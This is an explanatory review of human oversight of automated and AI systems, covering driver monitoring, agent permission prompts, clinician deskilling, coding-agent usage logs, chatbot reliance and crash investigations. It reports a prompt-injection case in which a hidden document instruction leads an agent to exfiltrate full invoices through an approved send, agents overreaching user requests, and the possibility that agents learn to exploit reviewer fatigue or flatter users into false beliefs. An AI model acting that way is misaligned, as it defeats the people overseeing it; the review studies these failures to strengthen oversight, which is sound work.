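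The experiment didn't test over-reliance, because the advice was always sound. It also didn't test whether a system can predict when people need help, because the selective AI withheld advice at random. Where the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. The difference in how receptive confident people were may therefore come from this unnecessary advice making them less receptive, rather than from the selective AI's silence making them more so.

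### Watching the driver

Many cars with driving assistance monitor the driver's attention with a camera aimed at the face or a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel, since it would be impractical to make the driver answer a question before every bend. If the driver looks away or lets go for too long, the car typically shows a warning, then adds sounds or vibrations, and may eventually slow down.

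In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a car that steered itself very reliably but not perfectly. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into a stationary car or a bag in the road while looking straight at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, but many apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

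Monitoring can therefore catch a driver who isn't looking, but not one who is looking and wrongly expects the car to act. Stronger alerts wouldn't help the second driver, whose eyes are already on the road and hands already on the wheel. They would also annoy attentive drivers whenever the sensor wrongly judged them inattentive. A better test of alerts would have two groups use the same car for weeks, one with alerts and one without, then measure how quickly each group responds when the steering fails without warning.

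*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed 12 people, who could describe times when they had watched an AI less carefully but often hadn't noticed at the time. The study then recorded gaze and physiological signals from 36 people while they worked with a coding agent that sometimes made errors without flagging them. Software could use such signals to prompt a distracted programmer, but a programmer who is looking straight at a faulty line can still assume it is fine.

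### Asking before an agent acts

Many AI agents ask for permission before they do anything risky, such as deleting a file. These prompts often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

A request that looks harmless by itself can also be harmful because of what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

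The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
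| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the evidence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts was small enough to be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each of the two had 7 harmful approvals out of 30. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked version than with the log, which fits the idea that a good aid makes checking easier. However, Hossain and colleagues cite another study in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors sooner but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

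The linked prompt depends on software that traces where the agent's files came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89% of violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of tests in which one agent did something harmful fell from 43% to 5%. The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when the software misses something.

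Another approach is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements with 113 people who weren't software professionals. One group had to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set separate rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. All three groups then supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

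The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than asking people to approve every action did. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. Yan didn't establish why they approved so many, but people who have already set rules may assume that any action that still reaches them is probably fine.

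Standing permissions may work better if they are narrower. Of the 16 people in the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 had said beforehand that they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The researchers' software limited each standing permission, such as to one folder or to email addresses at one company, and people granted them 3.5 times as often. These limits reduce the damage a careless click can do without requiring the person to be more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus their attention on actions that can't be.

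### What caution costs

Measures that reduce over-reliance tend to have drawbacks. People disliked the most effective kinds of forcing. Better approval prompts roughly doubled the time per decision and made people refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

The extra reviewing time and the refusals of harmless requests matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and people respond to the shortest prompt and the linked prompt as they did in the experiment. Replacing the shortest prompt with the linked one would then prevent one harmful approval in about every 325 requests. For each one prevented, people would spend about an hour and a half more on reviewing and refuse about 19 more harmless requests. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would wipe a company's database, but not if it would misplace a file. These estimates are also optimistic, because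 few people would keep reading carefully through hundreds of harmless requests.

Some measures, such as narrower permissions and software that blocks clear violations, require very little effort from the user. They reduce how much depends on the user's attention, so someone else has to set the limits correctly.

### Supporting the people who oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it, and so gets worse at spotting mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than good. The paper proposes six kinds of support, some for developers to build and others for employers to organise. It reports no experiments, but other researchers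 have tested some of its ideas.

| Kind of support | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view first, answering a question before a risky approval | Tested, with mixed results |
| Choosing what needs approval | Limits on what the agent may do alone, reviewing related actions together, automatic checks | Partly tested. Automatic blocking did well, but users' own rules did badly |
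| Monitoring reviewers | Tracking falling review times, planting known errors | A proposal for agents, with precedents elsewhere |
| Training | Learning which errors to expect, practising without AI | Training hasn't reliably prevented automation bias |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotating between assisted and unassisted work | Tested in a flight simulation |
| Job design | Reviewers who gain nothing from approving, rewards for careful review | Mostly untested, though pay for accuracy has helped a little |

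The evidence for rotation comes from a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. People in a flight simulation monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and everyone was poor at noticing its failures. Some of them then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had only watched. A programmer who regularly writes some code without an agent might also benefit, but a short simulation can't show how long the effect would last.

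Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage to check whether screeners are alert. Planting errors in an agent's work would similarly reveal reviewers who had stopped reading, and reviewers would encounter errors more often. But they would spend time on fake problems, and the software would have to prevent anyone from using the faulty work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for the measure instead of the goal. For example, if an employer tracks reading time, a reviewer can leave the work open on screen without reading it.

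Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could reveal that the agent has learned to exploit fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time. Much of their evidence for decline comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. A direct test would regularly measure, over several months, how many errors the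 same people catch while overseeing agents.

### Seeing, anticipating and redirecting

Most of the tested measures serve observability, one of the three requirements of Coactive Design. Explanations, confidence scores and fuller approval prompts show people more of what the machine is doing or why, and have worked best when they also made its output easier to check. Driver monitoring also serves observability, but by letting the machine detect what the person is doing. Cognitive forcing doesn't fit any of the three requirements, because it changes how the person thinks without changing how the person and the machine exchange information and control.

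Less evidence supports predictability. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a study in which descriptions of an AI's general behaviour helped people choose when to rely on it. A selective adviser could also be predictable if it withheld advice according to a rule that people could learn, but the adviser in the finance experiment withheld it at random.

Directability has the least experimental support. In most of these experiments, people could only accept or reject what the machine offered. Hossain and colleagues changed what people saw but always gave them the same choice between approving and denying. Yan changed the kind of control people had, and they ended up with less protection. Bhatt and Mayer (2026) propose in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* that people should be able to accept, reject or modify an AI's suggestions at any time, but they haven't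 tested this.

This is a serious gap for coactive systems, whose users often need to correct the machine partway through an action. Researchers could fill it by letting some people edit an agent's next step and others only veto it, then planting errors that appear after the agent starts work. People who can edit might catch more errors because they are more involved, or fewer because they are busy with details.

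## Records of systems in everyday use

Researchers running an experiment decide who gets the system, what it does and when it fails. In everyday use, people choose when to switch it on and how closely to watch it, and they may use it for years. Hospital files, software logs and cameras in cars record some of what they do. The company that sells the system often holds these records, and outsiders then see only what it publishes.

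### Attention in partly automated cars

Many cars now have partial automation, which can steer, brake and accelerate on suitable roads while the driver supervises. Researchers have fitted cameras to cars and recorded weeks of ordinary driving to find out whether drivers do supervise.

In a 2021 study, Ian Reagan and colleagues filmed 20 people for a month, some of whom drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. At first, these drivers were about as engaged with the system on as when they steered themselves. By the end of the month, signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, had become more than twice as common with the system on. With it on, they were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they steered themselves.

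In 2024 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car warned them when it sensed too little force on the steering wheel, about once every three miles. In about half of these cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor doesn't detect whether the driver is watching the road. Over the weeks, drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, usually by nudging the wheel, but they kept doing other things between warnings.

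The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, worked on both studies. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want to know what causes them, and they have little reason to favor carmakers.

A month is too short to show how people behave once a system is completely familiar. In 2019 Naomi Dunn and colleagues compared drivers who owned partially automated cars with drivers who had borrowed one for four weeks. The owners were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as with it off, while the borrowers were less likely to be distracted with it on. This is consistent with drivers paying less attention as they get used to a system, but the owners and borrowers were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that any driver's attention changed over time.

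Other records are more reassuring. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, in a research programme partly funded by carmakers, collected data from 21 Teslas that had covered more than 100,000 miles on Autopilot. Drivers took over in a tricky situation about once every nine miles, and the researchers judged them vigilant enough to do so. But having to take over that often reminds drivers to keep watching. A more reliable system would give them much less practice, so this result may not hold for newer cars.

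### Crash rates and insurance claims

Inattention matters mainly if it leads to crashes, and crash rates are easy to misread. Tesla's published figures once implied 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with only the car's basic safety features. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, pointed out that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. When he allowed for this, the difference shrank to 10%.

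A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the software is on. If motorways make up 90% of the miles driven with the software and 40% of the miles driven without it, the crash rates are 1.2 and 2.2 per million miles respectively. The software then appears to cut the crash rate by 45%.

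Insurers avoid part of this problem by comparing similar cars with and without the equipment, whatever road they are on. In 2024 the Insurance Institute and its sister organisation, which analyses claims, reported that automatic emergency braking and similar features reduced claims for Nissan and BMW models, but partial automation brought no convincing further reduction. Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes of some kinds, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

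Claims data are also limited because an insurer usually knows what equipment a car has but not whether it was on. If drivers used partial automation for 10% of their miles and it halved crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by about 5%, which is easy to miss. The insurers' results are good evidence against a large overall benefit, but they can't rule out a useful benefit, or a modest harm, during the miles when the system is on.

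### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021.

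The clinics were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

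In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after, but both were too rare for the study to detect a moderate change.

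The patients also changed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The difference in detection rate didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. There were 795 eligible examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, including those with AI. Busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI. The study had no comparison clinic without the software over the same period, so it can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed that winter.

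Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark something, in which case "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It seems unlikely that doctors with decades of experience would forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, who replied to the study, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI help. A habit of waiting would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would do the same harm when the software was off.

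In another reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks on doctors' performance with and without it. Their account is plausible, but the study reported no improvement elsewhere that would make up for the missed adenomas.

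Budzyń and colleagues answered that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test them. They also argued that earlier trials of the software may have overstated its benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they use AI, and later in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial at that later stage would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection would be only 2 points higher than before the clinic bought the software.

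The European Commission and a Japanese public research body paid for the study. One of its senior authors, Yuichi Mori, has received fees and a loaned device from Olympus, which makes the software. That connection would give him more reason to play down the result than to exaggerate it.

Another study suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, discusses research by T. Okumura and colleagues (not the Okumura behind the naming game) and calls it a reassuring signal. Both results could be right, since software that marks growths might teach some doctors what to look for while making others less watchful. A stronger test would introduce the software at clinics in a random order and keep measuring doctors' unaided detection rates at all of them.

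### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Software agents leave much more detailed records than doctors do. Anthropic can see when users of Claude Code approve an action, let the agent run without approvals, or stop it. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and earns more when people use it for longer tasks.

Blockchain News reports figures from the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had used the agent for about 750 sessions let it run without any approvals in more than 40% of them, about twice the share for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. The 5% figure is close to the 4.5% that Baumann and colleagues found in their independent collection of sessions.

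People who trust the agent more also stop it more often. More interruptions can mean better supervision rather than less trust. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but once they let it run freely, interrupting is the main way left to correct it. Experienced users may also notice sooner when the agent is going wrong.

The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because experienced users' turns are probably longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each prompt from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, and each prompt from an expert about twelve. If those figures also hold for new and experienced users, new users who interrupt 5% of turns interrupt once every 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns interrupt about once every 133. The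 comparison is rough because one analysis defined experience by the number of sessions and the other by how much the user seemed to know about the task. But it shows that people can interrupt a larger share of turns while interrupting less often per action.

These figures don't prove that individual users changed. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before 750 sessions, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

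A more basic problem is that logs record what people did, but not whether it was right. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns. One user interrupts nine of those ten. Another interrupts nine turns that were going well and misses every error. Both have an interruption rate of 9%. Someone has to check the agent's work to tell these users apart, and the log often ends before anyone does. Anthropic acknowledges in its analysis of expertise that it can't see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

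The same problem affects the 97% of permission requests that users approved. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they engage when they have something substantial to judge. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully than permission requests.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, so that the right answer was known. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

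This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, although the testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about damaging it. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also reported on sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks could explain some of that gap.

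### More agent output than anyone can read

Closer supervision takes time, and Anthropic's own staff are running short of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

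A simple formula from research on robot teams shows why faster agents make this worse:

agents one person can keep busy = (time an agent works alone + attention it then needs) / attention it then needs

If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can keep six agents busy. If a new model does the same work in five minutes, that number falls to 3.5, and any further agents wait. The person can get back to six by spending one minute on each check instead of two. An employee under pressure to produce more therefore has a reason to check less, even if the agents are no more reliable than before.

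Anthropic also estimated how long it would take an employee to read everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

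Non-technical employees as a whole would need about half their working week to read the output of their AI systems. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for ordinary prose but fast for a contract or computer code. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the output of theirs.

This rules out reading everything, but good supervision may not require it. A manager doesn't read every email their staff write, and a programmer can test code without reading each line. It would be more worrying if people had stopped reading the parts that matter, but word counts can't show whether they have.

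Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, or by having one agent sort the requests or review other agents' work. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. These arrangements reduce how much employees have to watch themselves, but an agent that reviews another may miss the same errors, especially if both run on the same model.

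The agents also make poor use of the attention they get. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects this to an older argument in automation research that a machine needs some information about what its human partners are doing. In the terms of Coactive Design, the engineer can't easily see which request matters, and the agent can't detect when the engineer is busy with something more important.

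Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the report's motives, shortly before the company was expected to list on the stock market. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had noted of an earlier study that the company benefits when its technology looks revolutionary. A shortage of human attention is also a good argument for products such as auto mode, which require less of it. Anthropic's staff are also far from typical, since one described constant pressure to use Claude for everything.

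### Chats in which people hand over their judgement

People also rely on AI for decisions that no test suite can check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead authors worked at Anthropic, and others came from the University of Toronto and a separate research group. Language models rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read people's private messages.

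They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from their own judgement. The chatbot might encourage a false belief, for instance by agreeing that the user's colleagues are spying on them. The user might let it decide a moral question, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or the user might let it act for them, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

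Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Most of these conversations showed only a risk. The researchers found signs that people had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people wrote that they regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted, in comments such as "it wasn't me".

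These rates may be too low or too high. Someone who regrets a message may never return to say so, which would make the true rate higher. But when severe cases are rare, even a good classifier's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 300 conversations in a million are truly severe, and the classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would report a rate of 0.08%, close to the published figure, although most of the flagged conversations would be harmless. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with people's, and more than 95% were within one level of each other, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

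Asking an AI what to do isn't necessarily a mistake. Patients defer to doctors, often sensibly, and a shy person may be glad of help with a difficult message. A chat log can't show whether the chatbot changed the person's decision because, unlike in Anthropic's randomised trial with analysts, there is nothing to compare that decision with.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs of lost judgement rose over that period. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Complaints about simple errors may also have fallen as the models improved, which would make other conversations a larger share of the total.

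Users rated conversations with these signs more positively than average. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't know they had been misled. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, since many of those conversations included regrets. The records don't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply, but the pattern fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted an agreeable chatbot more than a critical one.

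These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They gave it sets of replies to 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common this behaviour was, so training a chatbot on such scores wouldn't have removed it.

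## Accident investigations and case reports

Accident investigators work backwards from a single failure, using flight recorders, car computers and camera footage, whereas usage logs cover millions of ordinary sessions. Doctors who write case reports work much as investigators do, using a patient's medical history and, recently, the patient's chat logs.

### Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS was conventional automation with fixed rules, not AI, but the accidents show what can happen when a person and a machine make opposing control inputs.

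That control was the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pilots adjust with thumb switches to keep the aircraft from climbing or diving. Boeing let MCAS move it too, so that the MAX would handle like older 737s when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go. No single movement looked disastrous, but if a pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees further nose-down after four rounds.

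On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived about 12 minutes after take-off. A different crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but their written report didn't mention cutting the power.

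The Ethiopian crew also cut the power to the motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the backup hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors instead of a single cause. These included the reliance on one sensor, that sensor's poor calibration, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and poor coordination between the pilots. Ethiopia's investigators gave the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by faulty sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had the same recordings, objected that the Ethiopian finding should also have included how the crew handled the stabiliser and engine thrust.

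MCAS failed on observability, predictability and directability. Boeing's pilot manuals didn't explain it before the first accident, and an alert that should have warned the Lion Air crew that the sensors disagreed didn't work. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but this didn't work against MCAS. The thumb switches stopped it only temporarily. MCAS also didn't use the pilots' corrections, although 20 in a row were strong evidence that its sensor was wrong. Boeing later changed it to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once per event.

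### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

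| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
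| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg in time but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

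Uber added a one-second hold on hard braking so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms and the operator could take over. After the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

Without the hold, the car could have started braking before impact, but it probably would not have slowed much. Braking at the software's maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed at which it hit Herzberg to roughly 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph. The software's earlier errors mattered more. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

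The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test the braking also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

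The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber.

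Observability failed in both directions. The operator had no sign that the software kept changing its classification, and the software had no information about where she was looking, even though a camera was filming her. Predictability failed because Uber's braking rule depended on the operator watching the road, which she often wasn't doing. Directability worked in that the operator regained control as soon as she turned the wheel, but by then it was too late.

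### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise controls steering and speed, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road. A camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two cars using the hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) gives the final findings on both crashes.

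In San Antonio, Texas, a driver was following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station when he approached a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane.

- **29 seconds before impact:** an alert told him to look at the road.
- **12 seconds:** the road ahead gave a clear view of the Honda.
- **8 seconds:** he got a second alert.
- **Last 5 seconds:** he looked at the screen for 4 seconds in total and at the road for 1 second, in three short glances. He got no alert.
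- **Impact:** the car hit the Honda at about 75 mph, where the limit was 70.

Ford's system gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for 5 continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96% of the time without an alert. Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, looks for an alert once a driver has looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, but the system rated him as attentive during the last 5.

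Eight days later in Philadelphia, a driver with an estimated blood alcohol level of about twice the legal limit drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. She received an alert 26 seconds before impact. For the last 5 seconds, the camera system recorded her as looking at the road, but a photograph taken 2 seconds before impact showed her holding something that looked like a phone. Investigators had a test driver hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in the same vehicle model. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the road.

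Her speed shortened the time she had to react. A driver on that road could see the stopped cars for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with almost 8 seconds at 45 mph. Another car had just swerved around them and may have blocked her view for part of that time. Ford's recorder kept only 2 seconds of data about the traffic ahead, so investigators couldn't tell how long her view was clear.

The cars could do little to help in either crash. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles by design, because at long range it could mistake signs and bridges for cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control wasn't a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this limit. Emergency braking was on, but it activated only at the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a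 confidence of 0.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have resulted from its driver's drunkenness. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Other contributing factors were her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise. Drivers could use BlueCruise with that function off, or set the function to allow 20 mph over the speed limit.

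Ford stressed that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, KTVZ reported. Ford also stressed that one driver was drunk, according to Shepardson. That driver's criminal case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday. The design of the attention monitoring was inadequate, but the monitoring seems to have worked as designed, so Ford's statement is consistent with the findings.

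The main failure was in observability, because the system couldn't tell a driver who was watching the road from one who glanced at it or looked at a phone in the same line of sight. Predictability also failed, because drivers couldn't learn from the manual that cruise control would not respond to a stopped car when travelling at motorway speed. Both drivers could have braked or steered at any time. The car could use alerts to redirect the driver, but in San Antonio they worked for only a few seconds.

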